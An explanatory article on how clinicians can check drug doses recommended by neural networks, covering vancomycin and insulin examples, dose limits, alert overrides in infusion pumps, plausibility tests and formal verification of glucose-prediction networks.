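# How to check a drug dose recommended by a neural network: safe ranges, plausibility tests, track record and explanation

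## How a neural network comes to recommend a dose

A dosing model is a program that takes a patient's data and returns either a dose or a prediction that someone can use to choose one. According to *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities to Guide Precision Dosing Strategies*, the first tool that modelled both how the body handles a drug and how it responds appeared in 1969, for patients on anticoagulants, and researchers began applying neural networks to such problems in the 1990s. Iancu, Leb and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in medication prescription*, reviewed 36 studies of machine-learning methods for choosing doses. Nineteen covered the blood thinner warfarin, and the rest covered drugs such as vancomycin, heparin and insulin. Fifteen of the 36 used neural networks.

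Clinicians can check a formula by working through it again, but a neural network gives them no comparable steps to follow. They must instead judge whether its dose is safe using other checks, such as limits on the dose, tests of how the dose changes when the patient's data change, mathematical proofs, clinical evidence, explanations and human review. How much each check can catch depends partly on how the network was built.

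### Dose, clearance and exposure

The dose is the amount of drug that goes in. What the drug does depends more closely on exposure, which is its concentration in the blood summed over time. Pharmacologists write exposure as AUC, for "area under the curve". Clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the body frees of the drug per unit of time. After enough regular doses, intake and removal balance (a condition called steady state), and a simple relation holds:

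daily exposure = daily dose ÷ clearance

A drug's therapeutic window is the range of exposure that is high enough to work but too low to harm. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, has a narrow window. High levels can damage the kidneys, and low levels can leave the infection untreated. The kidneys also remove most of the drug from the body, so kidney damage slows its removal. *AI Models to Assist Vancomycin Dosage Titration* (Wang, Ong and Fu, 2022) cites a guideline target of 400 to 600 for the ratio of exposure to MIC, the lowest concentration that stops the bacterium from growing.

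A hypothetical woman weighs 75 kg and has an infection that calls for vancomycin, and her kidney function is falling. A dosing model recommends 1,500 mg intravenously every 12 hours, or 3,000 mg a day. If her clearance is 6 litres an hour, her daily exposure at steady state will be 3,000 ÷ 6 = 500 mg·h/L, which is the middle of the target range for a bacterium with an MIC of 1 mg/L. If her clearance has dropped to 3 litres an hour, the same dose gives 1,000 mg·h/L, far above the range.

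The excess takes several doses to build up. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest common description of this process, the one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume from which the drug disappears at a rate proportional to its current concentration. If that volume is 52 litres for the constructed patient, about a quarter of each dose is still in her body when the next one is due at a clearance of 6 litres an hour, and half of it is at 3 litres an hour. Clearance can change quickly in critically ill patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* lists sepsis, organ dysfunction, fluid shifts and kidney replacement therapy among the causes.

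### Rules that a clinician can read, and networks

A weight-based formula of 20 mg per kilogram gives the constructed patient 1,500 mg. Anyone can repeat the multiplication, and anyone can see that the formula contains no term for the kidneys. (Standard vancomycin recommendations usually do take kidney function into account.)

A written protocol has more steps, but each is just as open. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, print one for long-acting insulin, which they used as a comparison for their own system. The change in dose depends on glucose before breakfast:

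| Glucose before breakfast (mg/dL) | Change in insulin dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | −2 |
| 80–109 | 0 |
| 110–139 | +2 |
| 140–179 | +4 |
| 180 or more | +6 |

A nurse who finds an order for 6 extra units at a glucose of 95 knows at once that something has gone wrong.

Readable rules can still give poor doses, which is a major reason to try other methods. In three years of records from Singapore General Hospital, Wang, Ong and Fu found that only 34.1% of vancomycin injections brought the trough level (the concentration just before the next dose) into the desired range of 14 to 20 mg/L. Published vancomycin protocols reached their own targets in 35.4 to 56% of cases.

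A neural network is also a formula, in that the same inputs give the same output, but it contains too many fitted numbers for a person to follow. *A Clinical Prediction Model to Predict Heparin Treatment Outcomes* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network for heparin, a drug that slows clotting. Its inputs include age, weight, the total heparin dose and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. These pass through three layers of 32, 64 and 24 units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A final layer then gives the probabilities that the patient's clotting time will be too short, in range or too long. The network has 32 × 64 + 64 × 24 + 24 × 3 = 3,656 weights, not counting the constants or the weights applied to the inputs.

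To set the weights, a training program compares the network's output with what happened in past records, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Li and colleagues ran through their training records 5,000 times. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but none of them represents clearance or any other quantity that a pharmacist could look up and dispute. By contrast, the fitted numbers in a conventional pharmacokinetic model include clearance and volume.

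Giving up readability does not reliably improve accuracy. Iancu and colleagues found that, in studies comparing several methods on the same task, a neural network performed best in only 1 of 13 comparisons. Methods based on decision trees or regression did better, except for heparin.

### Copying past doses

In the most direct design, the network outputs the dose itself. The makers collect records that pair a patient's data with the dose a clinician chose, and they train the network until it reproduces those doses closely. In an early example from kidney medicine, Gabutti, Lötscher and colleagues (2006) tested networks that predict how much epoetin, a drug against anaemia, a dialysis patient needs (*Would artificial neural networks implemented in clinical wards help nephrologists*).

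Sirman and colleagues did the same for vancomycin, but used synthetic data that imitated clinicians' dosing instead of real records. Their network outputs a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Kidney function is not among them, so two patients who match on all five get the same dose even if one has failing kidneys. The difference can affect the dose only later, once the drug has accumulated and the measured concentration has risen. The network was a test case for a method of proof, so the omission is not a serious fault, but it shows how a dose can fit every input the network receives and still be wrong.

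Past doses are also a doubtful standard when most of them missed their target. Wang, Ong and Fu faced this problem with a model that uses decision trees instead of a neural network. When a dose missed the trough range, they replaced it in the training data with the next dose that brought the same patient into range. They left out patients who never reached the range, and only 56% of patients remained. A model trained this way has no examples from the patients who were hardest to dose.

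A wrong output from an imitating network therefore tends to look like an ordinary dose. For the constructed patient, the wrong output would be 1,500 mg every 12 hours, which suits many people of her weight whose kidneys work normally.

### Predicting the response, then picking a dose

In another design, the network predicts what would happen at each candidate dose, and a separate step picks one. The Anemia Control Model, which the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care makes and uses in its European clinics, works this way. *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Once a month, the network takes in a patient's haemoglobin history, other laboratory values, and recent doses of iron and of the drugs that stimulate red-cell production. It then simulates future haemoglobin for a range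 of possible doses. A scoring rule rates each simulated result against clinical targets, and the system suggests the dose with the highest score. It makes no suggestion if the records contain a wrong unit or route of administration, or if the patient has missed many treatments.

This design lets a clinician check the prediction as well as the dose, because next month's blood test will show how far off the prediction was. It also has two possible sources of error, since the prediction can be wrong or the scoring rule can be set to the wrong target.

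The heparin system shows both. For each possible dose, Li and colleagues compute the probability that the patient's clotting time will fall in the target range. They recommend the dose with the highest probability, even if that probability is low, such as 40%. The target range also differed between their two sources of data. It was 60 to 100 seconds in the Boston records and 35 to 45 in the Beijing records, so a clotting time of 50 seconds counted as too little heparin in Boston and too much in Beijing.

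Their results include clear examples of doubtful recommendations. In the Boston records, 1,718 patients had received too little heparin to reach the range. The model recommended more than the clinicians had given for 1,240 of them, but not for the other 478. Li and colleagues also concede that a higher dose for an undertreated patient may overshoot the range.

### Training on a reward

Training on clinicians' doses relies on the assumption that expert performance is optimal. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that patients' outcomes do not always support this assumption, so they used reinforcement learning. In this method, the developers define a reward, a number that scores the patient's condition after each dose. A policy maps the patient's recorded state to a dose, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over a sequence of doses. The AI Clinician, which recommends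 fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, is a well-known example.

Trial and error on real patients would be dangerous, so the team first built a patient model, which predicts how glucose will change after a given insulin dose. They used the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to develop and test it, then trained the policy against it. The policy proposes a dose between 1 and 40 units, the patient model returns the next state and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so with seven steps a day, a reward one day ahead counts for about half as much as an immediate one (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Training also penalises doses that stray from what clinicians gave, so the policy learns partly by imitation and partly from reward.

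The policy is trained to maximize a reward, which in this system ranges from −1 to 1. Any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL scores −1, so a reading of 65, which a glass of juice can correct, gets the same score as a reading of 30, which can cause a seizure. The reward also falls to −1 for very high readings.

The simulated patient is another source of error. On held-out patients, its glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average. The team's target range starts at 3.9 mmol/L, so with an error of that size, a patient predicted to be at 5.5 could actually be at 3.4, which is too low. If the patient model underestimates the effect of large doses in some kind of patient, training will push the policy towards large doses for those patients. The policy can then recommend a wrong dose that hardly any clinician would have prescribed, which is easier to spot than an ordinary-looking mistake if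 someone checks. In continuing work on such policies, *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) applies a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action, to insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes.

### Who acts on the recommendation

Dosing systems differ in what happens between computing a dose and injecting it. Some advise a clinician. A nephrologist accepts or rejects each suggestion from the Anemia Control Model, and in a 16-patient trial of the reinforcement-learning insulin system, a physician confirmed the doses twice a day.

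Other systems advise the patient, who may have no training in pharmacology but knows what they are going to eat. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including one of ABC4D, an insulin calculator that adapts to its user by comparing each meal with earlier ones. Participants accepted 78.7% of the meal doses ABC4D recommended, compared with 93.5% of those from a standard calculator.

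A closed-loop system takes measurements, computes each dose and delivers it without human approval. One example is the neural-net artificial pancreas, a network trained to reproduce an older insulin controller. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in which a network detects meals from the patient's data and delivers insulin for them. About one in six detections (16.6%) was false. A clinician could decline a dose suggested for a false meal, but a closed loop can deliver that insulin when the patient hasn't eaten.

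Automated dosing can use a readable model. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* (Angehrn, Haldna and colleagues, 2020) describes Basal-IQ, an insulin pump feature that fits a straight line to recent glucose readings and suspends insulin if glucose is below 70 mg/dL or predicted to fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. A patient can understand that rule and predict when the pump will stop. When a neural network sets the dose in a closed loop, the patient can't understand how it does so or predict the result, and no one reviews the dose before the pump delivers it.

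### Average performance and the single dose

Checking whether a dosing model is good on average is separate from checking whether a particular dose is right for this patient, because a small average error can include a few large ones. The insulin policy's doses differed from clinicians' doses by an average of 1.10 units in the main test. That average could result from every dose being off by about one unit, which would be harmless in most adults, or from nine doses in ten matching exactly and the tenth being off by 11 units.

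A track record can show how often, on average, the model's vancomycin doses have brought other patients into the target range. Whether the constructed patient's own dose will do so depends largely on her clearance. At 3,000 mg a day and an MIC of 1 mg/L, her exposure is within the target range of 400 to 600 only if her clearance is between 5 and 7.5 litres an hour. Because her kidney function is falling, her clearance may have been within those limits yesterday but not today.

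## Setting dose limits around the network

After the network recommends a dose, a short, ordinary program compares it with limits that doctors and pharmacists chose in advance. Because the program checks each dose separately, it gives some protection regardless of how well the model performs on average. Anyone can read the limits and dispute them. The difficult parts are choosing the limits and deciding what should happen to a dose outside them.

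### Naming the harms and choosing the numbers

The work starts with a list of the ways in which the drug can hurt a patient. For vancomycin, the list would include the harms of too much and too little drug, and also a drop in blood pressure if the infusion runs too fast. Each harm points to a quantity that software can bound. (The same list later goes into the safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough to use.)

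A cap on a single dose, in milligrams, catches misplaced decimal points and confused units. It has to be high enough for the largest patient, so it gives a small patient little protection. A limit per kilogram of body weight fits the patient better, but it depends on the recorded weight. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a commentary on the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, discusses a 17-month-old child whose weight was wrongly recorded as 25 kg, which led to a twofold overdose. A per-kilogram limit would have allowed that dose, because the software would have divided a doubled dose by a doubled weight. Hospitals therefore need both limits, along with a check that the weight is plausible for the patient's age.

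A daily limit catches errors in dosing frequency. If a dosing model recommended 1,500 mg of vancomycin every 4 hours instead of every 12, each dose would pass a single-dose limit, but the patient would receive 9,000 mg a day.

Some errors can be detected only by comparing a dose with the previous one. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician, the reinforcement-learning system for sepsis, does not use the patient's earlier states when recommending a dose. It could therefore recommend a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), contrary to usual practice. A limit on the change from one dose to the next would prevent this, even if each dose were acceptable on its own.

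Limits can also depend on the patient's condition. A vasopressor dose that suits someone in shock is dangerous for someone whose blood pressure is already high, so the two need different ranges. But the software can only use what is in the record. As Habli and colleagues note, no device records the fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath. A model might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much, and a limit that relies on the same incomplete record could allow it.

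Maximum dose limits always allow a dose of zero, even when the patient needs treatment. Minimums are harder to write because zero is the right dose of most drugs for most people, so each minimum has to specify when the drug is needed, such as when blood pressure is very low.

Many dose limits come from guidelines, and others can come from records of past mistakes. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers set limits for the infusion pumps in a neonatal intensive care unit. Of the 601 reported medication errors they reviewed, 21 involved a wrong infusion rate. They used these to build test cases with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and with rates meant for a different drug. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, both correctly and with the mistakes, to see when the proposed limits triggered an alert.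 The makers of a dosing model can test their own limits the same way, by entering doses they know are wrong.

Dose limits can also come from ordinary practice. PSNet's *Chemotherapy dose limits set by users of a computer order entry system* (2014) summarises an analysis of more than 280,000 drug administrations at 82 oncology practices. The investigators identified a limit, based on body surface area, that 97% of providers did not exceed. Such a limit flags unusual doses, which are not always dangerous. It will also let common mistakes through where ordinary practice is poor, as with the Singapore vancomycin doses, most of which missed their target.

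The limits also need a margin for what happens before the next measurement. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, observe that safe reinforcement learning methods usually apply their constraints at the moment of decision, although a patient can come to harm between decisions. They make the constraint at each decision strict enough that the patient will very probably stay safe until the next one. A hospital can do the same by setting a limit well short of the level at which harm begins, and even further from that level when the next blood test is many hours away.

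### What happens to a dose outside the limits

A hard limit is a bound that the system cannot pass. A soft limit raises a warning, which the clinician can override. Hospitals already use both in "smart" infusion pumps, which store a library of drugs with limits for each.

Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, counted 5,589 entries that hard limits blocked at a hospital in Bogotá during 2023. The maximum for the vasopressor noradrenaline was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and staff tried to enter values from 0.9 to 280. For the sedative midazolam, the maximum was 15 mg an hour and the highest attempt was 200. The noradrenaline entry of 280 was 350 times the limit and must have been a slip, but an entry of 0.9, which the pump also blocked, could have been a considered decision for a patient in severe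 shock. A hard limit should therefore be set where hardly any patient could need the dose, with a soft limit below it for doses that are merely unusual.

Staff can also bypass a hard limit. About 34% of the infusions in Bogotá ran in a basic mode that does not use the drug library, so none of the library's limits applied. Similarly, a limit inside a dosing model's software has no effect on a dose that a nurse types into the pump by hand.

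When a recommendation breaks a hard limit, the software can either cut the dose to the limit or reject the recommendation. Cutting the dose can turn an obvious error into a plausible one. Suppose someone records the constructed patient's weight as 750 kg, and the network recommends 15,000 mg. If the cap is 3,000 mg, the software will pass on 3,000 mg, which is twice what the network recommended at her true weight. A pharmacist would question a dose of 15,000 mg but might miss the error at 3,000 mg. Rejection keeps the error visible and sends the case to a person or a standard protocol.

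Rejecting a recommended dose is riskier when nobody is there to take over. If a closed-loop pump stopped giving noradrenaline because of one strange recommendation, the patient's blood pressure could collapse within minutes. Such a system needs a fallback for each drug. For noradrenaline, it might briefly continue the last accepted rate and sound an alarm. For insulin, a pause is often safer, as in Basal-IQ.

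A reasonable policy is to lower a dose to the maximum only when it is slightly too high and the patient's data have passed their own checks, to log every such change, and to reject other out-of-range doses. Raising a dose to the minimum calls for more caution because the patient would receive extra drug that neither the network nor a clinician had chosen, so it is usually better to alert someone instead.

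### Penalties during training

Developers can also train a policy to avoid dangerous doses. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried this with the AI Clinician. They used a safety-engineering method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which links clinical hazards to requirements the model must meet. Experts disagree on how best to treat sepsis, so the team drew on clinical opinion and published research to define four situations in which a patient was probably getting too much or too little treatment.

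The definitions use two pressures, both measured in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and doctors use it as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. The team applied the definitions to 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

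| Patient's state | Hazardous choice | Decision points in this state | Clinicians made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluids at 20 mL an hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| MAP 55 or below and CVP 5 or below | No fluids | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluids (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

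Clinicians made at least one of these choices at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2% of the total. (The rows add up to 22,489, possibly because one decision can fall under two scenarios.) The original AI Clinician chose a hazardous action at 20,079 points. It did so significantly less often than clinicians in every scenario except the one with low pressure in both arteries and veins, where the difference was not statistically significant.

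The team then changed the reward, which had been positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if the patient had died. The new reward also subtracted 30 points for each hazardous choice, an amount the team found by trial and error. The retrained policy made hazardous choices at 18,929 decision points, 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original model. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because of the penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated.

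The change seemed to reduce the policy's performance only slightly. Using past records, Festor and colleagues estimated the retrained policy's value at 90 on the reward scale, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Some drop was inevitable because the new score includes the penalties. The team did not assess what happened to patients after the choices it had labelled hazardous.

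Even so, the retrained policy made a hazardous recommendation at about one decision point in 52. The penalty makes such recommendations less frequent but sets no limit on how often they occur, because it is simply added to the other rewards. The policy will still choose a hazardous dose when it predicts a later benefit worth more than 30 points. That prediction can be wrong, especially for states that are rare in the records, such as the one with only 661 examples.

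A limit enforced outside the model bounds the doses it can recommend to clinicians. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that rejects any vasopressor dose above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute when mean arterial pressure is above 95. If the pressure reading is correct and the software works, no such recommendation reaches a clinician, whatever the model has learned. Penalizing the model for recommending such doses is still useful, because each rejection leaves the clinician without a recommendation.

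The four scenarios are not ready to become hard limits, and Festor and colleagues give most of the reasons. Medicine has no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure, and central venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid volume. Some patients also need treatment that the rules would forbid. For example, doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high after a bleed around the brain. The team tried to exclude patients near the end of life, but probably missed some whose doctors had decided not to treat low blood pressure. Clinicians may also have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

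When a patient's mean arterial pressure was below 55, clinicians made the supposedly hazardous choice more than half the time. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but a hard limit would have overruled the doctors in all 15,630 cases, and a soft limit would have produced as many warnings. The list of hazards is also incomplete. Festor and colleagues mention rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs as one of the hazards still to add.

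### How warnings fail

A soft limit protects the patient only if someone acts on the warning. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) describes how a 16-year-old boy at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, took 38.5 tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, in 2013 instead of the one he was supposed to take.

Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, traces the error to a wrong unit. A pharmacist had asked the resident physician to change the dose to 160 mg. The resident typed 160, but the software kept the earlier order's unit, mg per kilogram. For a boy of about 38.5 kg, that made the dose 6,160 mg, or 38.5 tablets of 160 mg each.

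The software did warn of an overdose, but the doctor closed one alert and the pharmacist closed another, according to *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* by Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the university who wrote a book about the case. He adds that the institution's doctors received 30,000 alerts in a single month and its pharmacists 160,000. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts. The alerts also did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, according to a talk by Wachter that Seegert (2015) reports in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*.

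*When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (The World, 2016) describes a nurse who was the last person who could have stopped a boy's overdose. She thought the number of tablets was high and scanned the barcode on the first one, but the scan showed only that it matched the order, and the order was wrong. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he later recovered. A hard limit at ten times the usual dose would have blocked the order before it reached the pharmacy.

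Another patient died after a similar override. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a malpractice insurer's case report, describes a woman whose order for the heart drug digoxin was 625 micrograms a day instead of 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum without calling the doctor, which hospital policy required.

Clinicians override most warnings from infusion pumps. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about a large change in rate. The authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and could not tell from their data which overrides were justified.

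Hard limits produced 68% of the alerts that led someone to reprogram a pump. That figure partly reflects the study's method, because Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a "good catch". A clinician who meets a hard limit has to either reprogram the pump or leave the limit software.

Override rates for alerts from prescribing software are often high but vary widely. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a rate of 95.2% for 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Most of those alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and dose-range alerts were the next most common. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, reports that physicians overrode only 22 to 29% of alerts, although warnings about the maximum single dose were among the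 most frequent.

Clinicians are often right to override an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, though the study deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed. Dose alerts may deserve more attention than they get. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* covers 11,350 overridden "red" alerts at a hospital in Jeddah. Dose alerts made up 41% of them, and staff were less likely to respond appropriately to these than to other alerts. PSNet summarises a study of antibiotics in which overridden alerts were associated with dosing errors, and many of the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms.

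PSNet lists several remedies, including interrupting clinicians only for severe alerts and using patients' test results to decide when a warning is needed. For example, an alert about a drug that can damage the kidneys might appear only for patients at high risk. Soft limits on a dosing model should therefore produce few warnings, and the hospital should review any limit that clinicians almost always override.

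### The constructed patient's dose

The usual range for a vancomycin dose is 15 to 20 mg per kilogram, which is 1,125 to 1,500 mg for the constructed patient. Her recommended dose of 1,500 mg passes because it is at the top of this range. If her previous dose was the same, the recommended dose also passes a rate-of-change limit.

If her weight is correct, the range check has ruled out a misplaced decimal point and a confusion of units like the one in San Francisco. But it doesn't account for her kidney function. If her clearance has halved, she needs only about 750 mg on the same schedule. That is 10 mg per kilogram, which is below the range, so the check would flag the correct dose and pass the harmful one.

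A limit that depends on her condition would work better. The hospital could block a repeat dose whenever her creatinine has risen by 50% since the last dose, until someone measures her blood vancomycin level. But creatinine can take a day or more to rise after the kidneys begin to fail, so the block might come late. None of these limits can show whether the network used her kidney function or would have recommended 1,500 mg for anyone of her weight.

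## Testing whether the dose responds sensibly to the patient's data

To test whether the network used the example patient's kidney function, a pharmacist can double the creatinine in a copy of the patient's record, leave everything else unchanged and run the network again. If it still recommends 1,500 mg every 12 hours, it is not adjusting for kidney function, at least in a patient like this one.

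This plausibility test checks whether the recommended dose changes as expected from pharmacology when the patient's data change. The pharmacist needs only a copy of the software that accepts invented patient records, and doesn't have to see the network's weights.

### Changing one input at a time

Basic pharmacology usually shows whether a change in the patient's data should raise or lower the dose. A patient who clears less vancomycin needs less of it, and a heavier patient usually needs more.

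The dose should also change by the right amount. If clearance halves, the daily dose should halve. Suppose the constructed patient's clearance falls from 6 to 3 litres an hour and the network reduces her recommended dose from 3,000 to 2,850 mg a day. The dose has moved in the right direction, but her exposure would still reach 950 mg·h/L, far above the target range.

Some inputs have to change together. Hospital software often calculates creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, from creatinine, age and weight. If the tester changes the creatinine but not the creatinine clearance, the record describes a patient who can't exist, and the dose the network recommends is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real patient. The tester should also start from many different records, because a network can respond correctly in one kind of patient and wrongly in another.

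Other tests imitate errors in the data, such as the slight difference between two measurements of the same blood sample. A change that small should hardly affect the dose. Even a protocol whose rules people can read can fail this test. Montefiore Medical Center's *Vancomycin Dosing Guidance* (2025) sets the interval between doses at 12 hours for a creatinine clearance of 65 to 99 mL a minute and at 24 hours for 30 to 64. A fall from 65 to 64 halves the daily dose. A jump like this isn't necessarily a fault, but a patient whose result is close to the threshold may need a second measurement.

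Missing values are dangerous when software fills them in. Substituting an average creatinine, for example, can make failing kidneys look healthy. Substituting zero can be just as misleading. In *PMB-NN*, a study of networks that forecast glucose, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) entered zero for background insulin when it wasn't recorded, although the pumps may have been delivering it.

The table below lists tests for vancomycin in adults. The specific doses and intervals are Montefiore's.

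| Change to the record | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Creatinine clearance falls from 90 to 45 mL/min | Half the daily dose (interval of 24 hours instead of 12) |
| Creatinine clearance falls from 45 to 25 mL/min | No fixed schedule; blood levels determine when to give the next dose |
| Weight rises from 60 to 90 kg | Larger dose (1,250 mg instead of 750 mg) |
| Trough level rises from 12 to 25 mg/L | Smaller dose or longer interval |
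| Creatinine rises from 1.00 to 1.03 mg/dL | Little or no change |
| Creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL entered as 88, its value in µmol/L | No dose, and a query about the unit |
| Weight of 75 kg entered as 165, its value in pounds | No dose, and a query about the weight |
| Creatinine left blank | No dose until someone enters a value |
| Weight entered as 0 or 750 kg | No dose, and a query about the weight |

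A network can pass without matching these doses exactly, because hospitals use different doses. Montefiore, for example, starts a 75 kg patient on 1,000 mg, which is less than the usual 15 to 20 mg per kilogram. The test that enters pounds as kilograms is harder to pass than it looks, because some people do weigh 165 kg. The software can catch the mistake only by comparing the new weight with earlier ones.

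### Networks that predicted insulin would raise glucose

In some artificial pancreas designs, the network predicts glucose and a separate program chooses the insulin dose. *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, describes one such program. The program searches for the insulin infusion that keeps predicted glucose closest to a target, while other networks estimate how low and how high glucose might go. If the network wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, the program could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin, which can cause a coma or death.

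Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, tested three small networks for this fault. Each predicted glucose an hour ahead from the last 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses, recorded at five-minute intervals. The basic network had two layers of eight units. The split network sent glucose and insulin through separate units in its first layer, as physiological models do. The constrained network had the same split, plus limits on its weights that stopped extra insulin from raising the predicted glucose. The team trained all three on data from people with type 1 diabetes, who wore glucose sensors and insulin pumps for 38 days on average.

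A network can easily learn the wrong direction of an effect from such data. People often take a large dose of insulin just before a meal. The meal soon raises their glucose, but the insulin takes one to two hours to bring it down. The networks' inputs did not include meals, so the data showed a large dose of insulin followed by higher glucose an hour later. A network trained on these data can learn that insulin raises glucose.

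Kushner and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it. They had also left out stretches of data in which a meal fell between the inputs and the predicted reading. Some meals may have been missing from the logs, but other patterns in the data could have contributed.

To look for wrong responses, the team compared two identical copies of a network. Both received the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 unit larger in the second copy. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the extra insulin. An optimisation program then searched all permitted inputs for the largest rise in predicted glucose. The program either shows that extra insulin at that time can never raise the prediction, or it returns inputs that cause a rise. Anyone can run those inputs through the network to confirm the rise. The team repeated the search for each of the seven insulin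 inputs.

The search can cover every permitted input because each unit either passes on its total or outputs zero. For each combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula. The basic network has 16 units, so there are at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. This search requires the network's weights. Without them, a tester can still compare pairs of sample records, which can reveal a wrong response but can't rule one out. Proving anything about a whole course of treatment, in which each dose affects the next set of inputs, is harder.

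The basic and split networks both failed. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 unit of insulin raised predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. Some of these cases were unrealistic, such as one in which glucose zigzagged in a way that sensors seldom record. The team therefore repeated the search using 10,800 sequences of glucose readings from the trial, letting the program vary only the insulin. The worst errors were almost the same size.

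In one example from the split network, the recorded glucose values were 81, 79, 77, 76, 75, 72 and 43 mg/dL. With an insulin dose of 0.21 units 15 minutes before the last reading, the network predicted that glucose would be 181.4 mg/dL an hour later. With 0.31 units, it predicted a higher value, 207.7 mg/dL. The final fall of 29 mg/dL in five minutes was steeper than the team had allowed in its artificial sequences, so the last reading may have been a sensor error, but the network has to handle such errors in everyday use.

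The wrong responses were larger when glucose was normal or low than when it was high, and extra insulin is most dangerous when glucose is low. Kushner and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. High readings made up 48% of the training data and low readings only 6%. People with high glucose also often take insulin without eating, so the data correctly show their glucose falling afterwards.

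The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the problem. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 46 mg/dL for the basic network, 47 for the split network and 46 for the constrained network, although only the constrained network had the right direction throughout. Assuming that glucose would stay the same gave an error of 56. A network can predict glucose fairly well without learning what insulin does, because patients' records rarely contain two otherwise identical hours with different insulin doses.

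### Building the right direction into the weights

The signs of the constrained network's weights prevent it from getting the direction of insulin's effect wrong. An insulin dose affects the prediction along paths through several units, with a weight at each step. Kushner and colleagues required the weights on the insulin inputs to be zero or negative and the weights in the later layers to be zero or positive, so the product of the weights along every path from insulin to the prediction is zero or negative.

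For example, if the weights along a path are −2, 0.5 and 3, their product is −3, so an extra unit of insulin lowers the prediction by 3 mg/dL along that path when all its neurons are active. If any of them is inactive, the extra insulin has no effect along that path. The program reset a weight to zero whenever training pushed it past its limit.

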